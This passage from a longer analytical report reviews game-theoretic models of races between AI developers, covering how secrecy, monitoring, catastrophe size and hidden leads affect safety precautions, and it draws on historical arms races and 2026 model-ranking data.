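Fudenberg and Koh find that firms with this level of trust can no longer stop together once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56 units, so better monitoring that shortens the delay from above 2.3 to between these two values makes the outcome worse. A race is still possible below 0.56. In the model, two rational firms can race forever with a probability of up to 90% when the average delay is 0.5, and up to 30% when news is instant.

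An 8% chance that a rival would ever stop is very low trust. In this illustration, faster news does harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. The range is so low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of it justifies the risk.

If the discount rate is 1 instead of 0.1, stopping together is worth only 1.75 times as much as racing, and the same formulas give a higher range of 31% to 48%. At 40% trust, firms could no longer stop together once the average delay fell below about 0.9 units, and stopping first would be worthwhile only below about 0.33. More impatient firms could therefore fall into the same trap at much more ordinary levels of doubt.

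The model assumes that news of a stop is always true, but a real developer might announce a pause and continue in secret. Real pauses can also be reversed, which the model does not allow. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat of restarting might either push the race past the upper point or help firms stop earlier. The model does not include human gating either, so it applies to loosening that gating only by analogy.

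### Whether a larger catastrophe would restrain the race

In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard makes it easier for firms to stop, but Tan (2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision.

Tan models two states that could each be the first to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes almost the whole prize, but a catastrophe would hit both equally. Suppose AGI is worth 40, deploying it costs 20, it has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each state. A state that deploys first expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 − 20 = −8. A state that lets its rival deploy expects −20, because it bears the same risk of catastrophe and gets none of the prize. So it deploys, even though it expects a loss.

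If the catastrophe cost 1,000 instead of 100, the two results would be −188 and −200. Deploying first would still be better by 12, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. The "suicide region" is the range of AGI values at which a state deploys even though it expects a loss. In this example, a state deploys once AGI is worth 25. It expects a loss until AGI is worth 50 if a catastrophe costs 100, or 275 if it costs 1,000, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

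The arithmetic is correct, but it compares only two options, deploying first or watching the rival deploy. If neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than −8 or −20. Tan leaves this option out because the model starts when the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". This assumption separates Tan's model from those where high risk restrains the players.

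Suppose instead that a state thinks its rival would also hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth −20(1 − *q*), which is at least as good as −8 when *q* is 0.6 or more. If the catastrophe would cost 1,000, a *q* of only 0.06 is enough. So the size of the catastrophe matters a lot unless the state is certain that its rival will deploy. Tan's own comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this. In a nuclear standoff, a side that waits survives, and the more a war would cost, the more a side would need to gain from a first strike to launch one.

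*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* when AGI arrives. A country whose rival accelerates suffers this loss whatever it does, so *c* does not affect its decision. If the rival holds back, the country can avoid the loss by holding back too.

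Under their payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival holds back is at least *G*/*c*, where *G* is its expected gain from being more likely to get AGI first if it accelerates. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20. If both countries choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to 25%. Accelerating therefore adds 25 percentage points to a country's chance of being first, and *G* is 25% of 80, or 20.

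| Cost of catastrophe (*c*) | Probability that the rival holds back needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 15 | none is high enough |
| 30 | 67% |
| 100 | 20% |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, restraint requires the same level of trust as in the rumour game. In the third, a country that starts out 80% confident that its rival is holding back would give up restraint only after a rumour more than 16 times as likely if the rival had accelerated as if it had not. A larger catastrophe therefore makes restraint less vulnerable to suspicion.

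This requires both countries to know that the other also sees the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both assess it alike. If one country thinks *c* is 100 and its rival thinks it is 15, the rival will accelerate in any case. Once the first country learns this, it should expect acceleration, so the size of the catastrophe no longer affects its own choice, as in Tan's model. Developers that keep their safety assessments private make it harder for rivals to find out whether they agree about the danger.

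Tan also considers a state that distrusts its rival's safety work, giving its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Compared with an 80% chance, the 70% figure raises the state's expected loss from letting the rival deploy from 20 to 30 if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and from 200 to 300 if it means a loss of 1,000. Because the difference grows with the size of the catastrophe, the states most afraid of disaster can have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan concludes that a serious accident would not slow the race by itself, and might speed it up if each side thought its own AGI was safer.

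If the rival might hold back, this effect weakens but doesn't disappear. With the harm from a catastrophe set at 1,000, the state would need to see at least a 37% chance of its rival holding back before it did the same, compared with 6% when it thought both equally safe. A developer that cannot see a rival's human gating might easily assume that its own is better.

Tan's result also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. If the loser kept a quarter of the prize in the example, AGI would have to be worth 50 instead of 25 before either state deployed. Two companies that sell similar products are probably closer to this case than to one where the winner takes everything.

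Danger can also fail to restrain firms if it would continue after they stop, for example because a dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. Fudenberg and Koh sketch this variant of their model. A firm stops when its profit growth is less than the rise in hazard from one more unit of technology, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. Suppose profit grows at 0.5, the discount rate is 0.1, and one more unit raises the hazard by 0.2. If the current hazard is 0.1, the ratio is 1, and the firm stops. If the current hazard is 0.9, the ratio is 0.2, and the firm continues, because it already expects to lose most of its future profits and so loses little from the extra danger.

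Tan thinks reliable monitoring would help early in a race, because a leader that knew its rival was far from AGI could wait. But Tan expects monitoring to do harm near the end, because a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own rather than lose.

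## Why knowing a rival's position can be more dangerous than not knowing

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong and colleagues that appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, goes further than Tan. In its model, a disaster is usually more likely when developers know how strong the teams are. On this view, secrecy between AI developers does some good, and the danger comes from releases, leaks and test results that show a developer where it stands.

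### A race that trades caution for speed

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because the other teams never use their AIs.

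A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain that at an enmity of 0.4 a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally bad.

The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability counts compared with caution. If µ is 2, the strongest possible team can take every precaution and still beat a rival that takes none and has a capability just under 1. If µ is 0.5, even the strongest possible team, taking every precaution, loses to any rival that takes none.

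Lowering *s* is the closest thing in the model to loosening human gating. The teams each choose *s* once, simultaneously, and Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium in which no team would gain by choosing differently.

### Two teams, three states of knowledge

The table gives the winner's safety for *n* teams, and for two teams when enmity is 1 and µ is 2. Safety cannot exceed 1. In the formulas, *x* is the winner's capability and Δ is the gap between the two strongest teams.

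| What teams know | Winner's safety | With two teams | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 | 0% |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | *x*/2 | 33% |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | Δ | 42% |

When neither team knows anything, each has an even chance of winning. Suppose both take full precautions and one considers lowering its safety from 1 to 0.99. This would raise its chance of winning by about half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel. A larger cut leaves the team worse off. At a safety of 0.8, its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.476. So both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

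Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, the rival's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A team with capability *x* that chooses safety *s* therefore wins with probability *x* − *s*, and its AI then works with probability *s*. Its payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is half of *x*. A team with the maximum capability of 2 still takes full precautions, but one with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety of only 0.2. The stronger team always wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3.

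Finally, suppose both teams know both capabilities, which are 1.6 and 1.3. At an enmity of 1, the weaker team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster, so it drops every precaution and scores 1.3. The stronger team can raise its safety level only to 0.3 without falling behind, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster.

### Why the risk rises with knowledge

In this model, learning its own capability never makes a team more careful. The strongest possible team chooses no more safety than it would have without this knowledge, and every other team chooses less. A team that knows it is weak expects to lose anyway, so it gives up little by cutting precautions. This causes harm when both teams are weak, because then a careless team wins.

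Learning the rival's capability can push the risk either way. These are four possible pairings from the two-team example:

| Capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 60% | 30% |

Openness makes the race safer whenever the weaker team has less than half the stronger team's capability, which happens in half of all pairings. The average risk still rises from 33% to 42%, because a close race reduces safety by more than a wide gap can restore. In the second row the leader is 1.2 ahead, but full precautions use up only 1 of that lead, so the rest adds no safety. If µ were 1, no gap could exceed the lead needed for full precautions. By the same formulas, the gains and losses would then cancel exactly, and the risk would be 67% with or without knowledge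 of the rival.

The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when capability matters much more than caution (a high µ). Armstrong and colleagues explain that under private knowledge, a risky winner is possible only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks quickly as µ grows. Under public knowledge, the second team only has to be close behind the first, which stays fairly likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, the risk is 1.3% under private knowledge and 9.7% under public knowledge. With five teams, it is 0.5% and 22%. Adding teams lowers the risk under private knowledge here because they are less likely to all be weak, but raises it under public knowledge because the top two are more likely to be close.

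Knowing a rival's position can also be safer, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. A team that minds losing less has less reason to keep cutting safety in a close race. Developers could also reduce enmity. Bova and colleagues show that if every firm pledged half of any enormous profits to causes that all of them valued as much as their own gain, the effective enmity would halve.

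The zero risk in the example has little bearing on AI companies, which test their own models and so cannot stay ignorant of their own capability. Secrecy can, however, change whether rivals know each other's capability. The relevant comparison is therefore between 33% and 42%, or between 56% and 42% if losing matters less to rivals.

### When luck also decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. Their model has two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with the same trade-off between capability and safety. The state with the higher score is more likely to win, but the other may get lucky. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

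exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

Decisiveness, *m*, measures how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. Which effect is stronger depends on *m*. In their main illustration, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge is riskier when *m* is below about 6, and public knowledge is riskier above that. When *m* is close to zero, cutting corners gains almost nothing, so both states take full precautions whatever they know.

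The switch happens because luck raises safety most in close races, which are the races that make openness dangerous. By the model's first-order condition, two rivals that are exactly level and know it will each choose a safety of 2/(*me*). When enmity (*e*) is 0.9, that is 0.11 if *m* is 20 and 0.37 if *m* is 6. If *m* is 2, both take full precautions. Under private knowledge, the danger comes from weak states that expect to be behind, and they raise their safety much more slowly as luck becomes more important.

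Even when small leads settle everything, openness can add very little risk. With a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5% under both private and public knowledge. In a race of this kind, secrecy would gain almost nothing if small leads were decisive, and it would do harm if they were not.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and its developers are confident of rapid progress. In 2023 they warned that hype about imminent transformative AI could make the race needlessly dangerous, and cited experts who thought such progress was decades away. Developers' confidence has grown since then. A company that announces an automated research intern evidently expects to know its next steps, which by the second criterion puts the race closer to the region where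 openness is harmful. But companies that sell similar products share the market, so a small lead may not gain them much.

In a forum summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add that leading AI labs regularly published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. They attribute this to uncertainty about how the technology will develop. The observation is only weak support for openness, because we don't know how much the labs would have spent on safety without rivals. The researchers also caution against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

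Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. In that case both states take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. When neither knows its capability and enmity is 0.9, giving both states equal influence over the risk cuts their safety by up to 45%. This version fits AI developers better, since a trailing developer's unreleased model can also harm outsiders.

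### Evidence from past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four historical cases, one for each combination of knowledge and gap.

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

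The space race fits the case against openness. Before the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American government underestimated Soviet progress and gave its own satellite programme low priority. After the launch, the United States hurried. A test failed in December, and it put a satellite into orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from 1979, and its rivals, unaware of the programme, did not race to match it.

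The missile race suggests that not knowing can be more dangerous. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without showing it, and in 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Fearing that it was behind, the United States built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race.

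But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, but according to a historical account that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was certain. Learning that a rival is far behind may not slow a programme that already has money, staff and momentum.

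These cases illustrate the model rather than test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose cases that match the model, and the cases differ in much more than what rivals knew. South Africa was not competing to be first, and states that choose not to build nuclear weapons also fear sanctions and attack.

### Secret progress and patience

In a related problem, economists have studied whether a firm patents an invention sooner when it can see its competitor's progress. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model two firms that each improve an invention in secret. Improvements arrive at random times and vary in size. Either firm can patent what it has at any moment, which ends the race and leaves the other worse off. A firm that waits may get a better invention, but its rival may patent first.

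Hopenhayn and Squintani find that firms wait longer to patent, on average, when progress is secret. If each firm can see the other's progress, firm A is willing to patent a slightly weaker invention to get in ahead of firm B. B can see that A is near that point, so it becomes willing to patent at an even lower value, and A responds in turn. Secrecy interrupts this cycle because neither firm knows whether the other is close to patenting.

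Even when a firm can't see its rival's progress, it still fears that the rival will patent first. The longer it hears nothing, the more time it knows its rival has had to improve, so it becomes willing to patent at a lower value as the race goes on.

Their equations show the scale of the effect in a simple case. Suppose each firm makes one improvement a year on average, an improvement adds one unit of value on average (with small ones more common than large ones), the loser gets nothing, research is free, and firms discount the future at 20% a year. A firm with no competitor would patent once its invention was worth 5. Under secrecy, a firm starts the race almost as patient, willing to wait until its invention is worth about 4.8, but this threshold falls towards 0.83 over the years. If progress is public, the race ends by the time the two inventions have a combined value of 1.7.

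*Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) studies a game in which a firm does not even know whether it has a competitor, and finds that there too, private information reduces the losses competitors cause each other by moving early.

For AI developers, the closest equivalent of patenting is releasing a model. A company that knew its rival was about to release might cut its own testing short, whereas one that did not know might finish. This is a reason to keep release plans private. But the firms in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model cannot change how fast they do research, and their inventions are not dangerous, so we cannot infer from the result whether a developer would loosen human gating during research that outsiders cannot see. Waiting is also different for AI developers, because an unreleased model can still speed up their work.

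### Why the models disagree

The arguments for and against secrecy both rest on sound mathematics, and they conflict because they model different situations. The contrast is sharpest when two rivals are exactly level and know it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is the worst possible position because the gap is zero, so both abandon every precaution and disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's game without a lag, level rivals who start on the safety threshold and can see each other may pace forever without any risk.

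One reason is that teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once, as Fudenberg and Koh note in reviewing earlier work. A team cannot make its restraint depend on its rival's because it has no later move, so it can use information only to decide how many precautions to drop. When rivals choose repeatedly, the same information also lets them reward restraint and punish breaches. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible.

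Even when rivals make repeated decisions, visibility supports restraint only if the contest continues after one of them stops holding back. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, firms decide at every moment whether to keep waiting, but the race ends as soon as one firm patents, so the other cannot retaliate. Secrecy still makes these firms more patient. If developers come to believe that the first company to automate its research fully will win for good, their situation will look more like this patent race.

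The models also differ in what becomes known. Armstrong and colleagues vary what teams know about capability, but in all three conditions no team sees another's safety level before the race is over. Their result therefore doesn't count against letting an outside assessor confirm a developer's conduct without revealing its capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, conduct and capability cannot be revealed separately, because a rival's AI models show its past speed.

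*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people respond to each kind of knowledge. The experiment paired 338 participants as rival companies. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more but raised its chance of losing everything if it won. Participants could see the rival's progress and its previous choice.

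The rival's last choice had a clearer effect than its position. When a participant was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so participants who were behind were more likely to choose it. The effect of position was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Both findings come from exploratory analysis, done after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Since every participant could see the rival's position, the experiment cannot show whether hiding it would have made them more careful. The results do suggest that seeing a rival's choices can make participants less careful as well as more careful.

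The third difference is the size of the true gap. Armstrong and colleagues average over random pairings, many of them very unequal, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game with a hidden lag start level. A developer that learns its position is in one particular case, and the average may be a poor guide to it.

### Two months behind or ten

Suppose B is behind A and does not know by how much. Taking full precautions would set either developer back a year, and each regards a rival's victory as half as bad as a disaster. The table applies the single-choice models to a gap whose size both developers know.

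| | B is two months behind | B is ten months behind |
|---|---|---|
| A's safety, if the best score always wins | 0.33 | 1 |
| B's safety, if the best score always wins | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Risk of disaster, if the best score always wins | 67% | 0% |
| Risk of disaster, at a decisiveness of 6 | 29% | 1.5% |

On these figures, if B believed it was ten months behind and then learned that the gap was only two months, it would drop most of its remaining precautions, and A would have to drop many of its own to stay ahead. If B instead believed the gap was two months and learned that it was ten, both developers would become more careful. Luck reduces the risk in the close race, but that race is still the riskier one.

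In Fudenberg and Koh's game without a lag, A and B keep watching and responding to each other. The following calculation uses their illustrative numbers, a constant hazard of 0.9, a time unit of a year, and a leader that is exactly on the safety threshold. If A slows to the speed of safety while B races to catch up, B closes a two-month gap in four months, and then both can move at that speed. A benefits because it gives up only a small lead for lasting safety. Closing a ten-month gap would take 20 months, and A would gradually lose its advantage over that time, so it prefers to race forever. By this calculation, A slows down only if B is less than about three and a half months behind.

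A would now slow down only when the gap is small, but this result is sensitive to the hazard. At a hazard of 0.7, A would wait only for a rival little more than a month behind, so it would race in both cases. Above 1, it would slow down in both.

Whether news of a two-month gap leads to a race or to restraint therefore depends partly on what B can see afterwards. After a single leak, B would know that the race is close but could not watch A slow down, so it would be in roughly the same position as the teams that choose only once. Regular information about A's progress would let both developers make their restraint conditional.

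A single estimate of the gap also goes out of date. If A's unreleased models have doubled the speed of its research while B works at the ordinary speed, A's two-month lead grows to ten months in eight months. Unless B learns more, it will keep cutting precautions as if the race were still close.

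## Why a hidden lead can be hard to use

In the cases so far, the leader, A, has usually known that it was ahead. In practice, A may know almost as little as B about who is ahead, because B has unreleased models too. If A cannot measure its lead and nobody else can confirm it, the lead may be worth less than it seems, and how much less depends on what A wants to use it for.

### Spending a lead on caution

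A developer that is ahead can stop for extra checks as long as it stays ahead. Suppose developer A's best unreleased model is six months of progress ahead of rival B's best public model. B may be hiding up to eight months of progress, the amount it would make in four months of secret work at double speed. A's true lead is therefore between −2 and +6 months, and A considers every value in that range equally likely.

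A has a 25% chance of being behind, since two of the eight months in the range are below zero. If A halts development for three months of extra checks while B continues at the ordinary speed, the range becomes −5 to +3 months, and the chance of being behind rises to 62.5%. If B is still working at double speed, each month of checks reduces A's lead by two months.

| Months of extra checks | Chance A ends up behind, B at ordinary speed | Chance A ends up behind, B at double speed |
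|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 100% |

If A knew its exact lead and B worked at the ordinary speed, A could spend an average of 2.25 months on checks without ever falling behind. Even if an outside assessor told A only that its lead was at least three months, A could safely pause for three months.

There are two replies to this argument. First, falling behind may not be so bad. If second place still means a large share of the market, a developer might reasonably accept a 62.5% chance of it in exchange for a safer model. Checks that run alongside development also use up less of the lead than a complete halt. Second, a developer sure of its lead might not use it to be more cautious anyway, just as the Manhattan Project did not become more cautious once Germany's defeat was certain.

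Letting a rival catch up may not be safe, even when the size of the lead is known. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a leader that gives up its lead makes the race more dangerous. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard uses the risky technology while it is behind, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. So before giving up its lead, A would need to know how much B minds losing as well as how far behind B is.

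### Bargaining with a lead that rivals doubt

To persuade B to slow down, or to discourage it from racing at all, A needs B to believe in the lead.

Suppose B thinks there is a one in three chance that A is ahead. If A would claim to be ahead whether or not it was, B learns nothing from the claim. Suppose instead that an outside assessor tests A's model, and that the assessor always confirms a true claim and wrongly confirms one false claim in ten. If the assessor confirms A's claim, B's estimate rises to 83%. Without such an assessor, A would have to let B examine the model to support its claim, which could help B copy it. Seeing only the results may also help B, because B would learn that something is possible and worth investing in.

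Governments have the same problem with secret weapons. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long point out that if a state reveals such a weapon, its adversaries may find a way to counter it, but if it keeps the weapon secret, they won't take it into account when they judge the balance of power. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they doubt that the adversary could respond with countermeasures. That condition seems hard to meet in AI, where a rival with good researchers and enough chips may soon reach the same result on its own.

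Still, a state can gain from revealing part of what it has. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successes of this approach against the Soviet Union. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen writes that revealing a secret capability in a crisis makes sense when it can take the place of military action, make a confrontation less risky, or make up for weakness on the battlefield.

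The AI equivalent would be to publish what a model can do without revealing how it works. But developers usually publish their own scores, so a rival would have to take them largely on trust. According to Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, Google itself published the results for its Gemini 4 Argon model, and there was little independent verification because few people had access.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

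A leader could also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

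In the model, two states choose in each period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, which benefits its owner from then on, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the state that makes it and does lasting harm to the other. Nobody knows in advance which discovery will be transformative.

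Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the bargain ends and both go back to racing. The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only one of them is experimenting.

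The deal can depend on the size of the gap. In Stafford and Trager's main illustration, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one, which brings the winner 1 per period and costs the loser 4.

| Gap in discoveries | Would the leader share? | Would the laggard hold back? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | race |
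| 2 | yes | yes | bargain |
| 3 or more | no | yes | race |

With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. With a gap of three, the laggard is so unlikely to catch up that the leader has no reason to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would never drop out on its own and the stakes of transformative AI are high. If losing the race meant a loss of 1 per period instead of 4, no gap would work in this example, because the leader would have too little to fear from a race.

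Both states race regardless of the gap between them when ordinary discoveries are worth a great deal. If these discoveries are worth less, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because the laggard either accepts the bargain or gives up without one.

A hidden lead makes this bargain harder to reach. Suppose the gap is two, but B cannot see A's latest discovery and thinks the gap is one. B then refuses a deal that both would have kept if they had seen the same gap. A hidden lead also doesn't discourage a rival that is far behind, because the rival doesn't know its position is hopeless.

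Stafford and Trager do show that the parties need not see everything. In one extension of the model, the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research. The bargain can still hold if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or severe. In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. This bargain is more fragile because if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, and the deal collapses. In both extensions, the states cannot see everything that happens after the deal begins, but they still know the gap they started from, which two AI developers with unreleased models would not.

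If the leader pays the laggard to hold back instead of sharing knowledge, the gap grows, because only the leader is making discoveries. Eventually the laggard may no longer be a threat, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and resumes racing before it happens. The leader can foresee that too, so there may be no deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard strong enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. Money works better in some other cases, such as when discoveries are rare and the payments would last a long time.

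Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, approved by the UN General Assembly in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as just a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the two powers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. Some of the countries that held out for these guarantees were close to being able to build a bomb, which gave the nuclear powers a reason to agree. Historians dispute how far the treaty was really a trade, and some studies suggest that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to pursue weapons. The treaty also differs from the case of a hidden AI lead because everyone knew which countries were ahead.

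### Earning money from a lead

An unreleased model has no paying customers. Stafford and Trager note that a leader can probably hide its discoveries only while it isn't turning them into products, so a developer often has to choose between secrecy and income.

Releasing a model brings in money, but it also helps rivals. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, anyone can copy it. If it only sells access, a rival can ask the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. Xataka reports that OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps a model goes through before answering, which users don't see. OpenAI attributed the campaign partly to people linked to Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. This is OpenAI's own account, and we can't tell from it how much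 the campaign would have helped a rival.

Developers have found ways to earn money while exposing less of what their models can do. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1, which according to Xataka is the same model as its restricted Mythos 5.1 with added safeguards in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Google first offered Argon only to selected cybersecurity workers. Such restrictions make copying harder but also reduce the number of customers.

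Waiting to release a model also costs a developer revenue, because competitors sell something similar in the meantime. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an industry newsletter, judge that two recent models with public weights, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. If so, customers might no longer pay much extra for a model that its developer has held back for half a year. A hidden model can still repay its cost by speeding up the developer's research, but that income comes later, through better products.

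### How long public leads last

If leads are short, a hidden lead may end before its owner can do much with it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 tests into a capabilities index and records which public model ranks first. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, each held first place for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, first place would change hands about twice during a four-month hidden lag.

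These figures track individual models, so they count a change of leader even when a company's new model overtakes its own older one. By the dates in Epoch AI's tables, OpenAI led from September 2024 to November 2025, apart from about three weeks in spring 2025 when Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead. No single OpenAI model led for more than 98 days. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

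Leads between countries have lasted even longer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models were between four and 14 months behind, with an average of seven.

Another measure of how fast a lead disappears is how long models with public weights take to match the best closed ones. Anyone with enough hardware can run these open-weight models, so they set a minimum for what a rival can do. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the two groups for each day from January to late May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was clearly better statistically. The average lag was four months on that test, and six months when the open model had to have the higher score.

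The average score difference was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the top of the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The four-month figure is therefore probably low. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026.

This evidence covers only models that outsiders can test. Edwards and Emberson warn that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so the true gap may be larger. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro leads Epoch AI's ranking in June 2026, but the same data includes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without a score.

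A large hidden lead could coexist with a close public race. Suppose A is always six months ahead of B but releases each model six months after finishing it, while B releases its models immediately. Their public models are then equally good, and whoever released most recently will rank first, although A's real lead never shrinks. The permanent lead won by undetected racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model would also look like this from outside if the winner kept delaying its releases.

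The rankings provide some evidence against very large hidden leads. A developer a year ahead could take first place whenever it liked, and because first place attracts customers, it would give up a lot of money by letting rivals hold it. This argument is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2024, because developers now have stronger reasons to withhold models, including fear of what the models might do.

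### Whether uncertainty favours cooperation

If nobody can be sure of being ahead, racing might look like a bad bet to everybody. Drexler (2025), in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, makes this argument about states. He thinks uncertainty about AI will persist because it has several sources that more spending on intelligence cannot remove:

- Even experts disagree about what current and near-term AI can do, and new methods keep upsetting predictions.
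- AI that automates AI research makes progress faster and its direction harder to predict.
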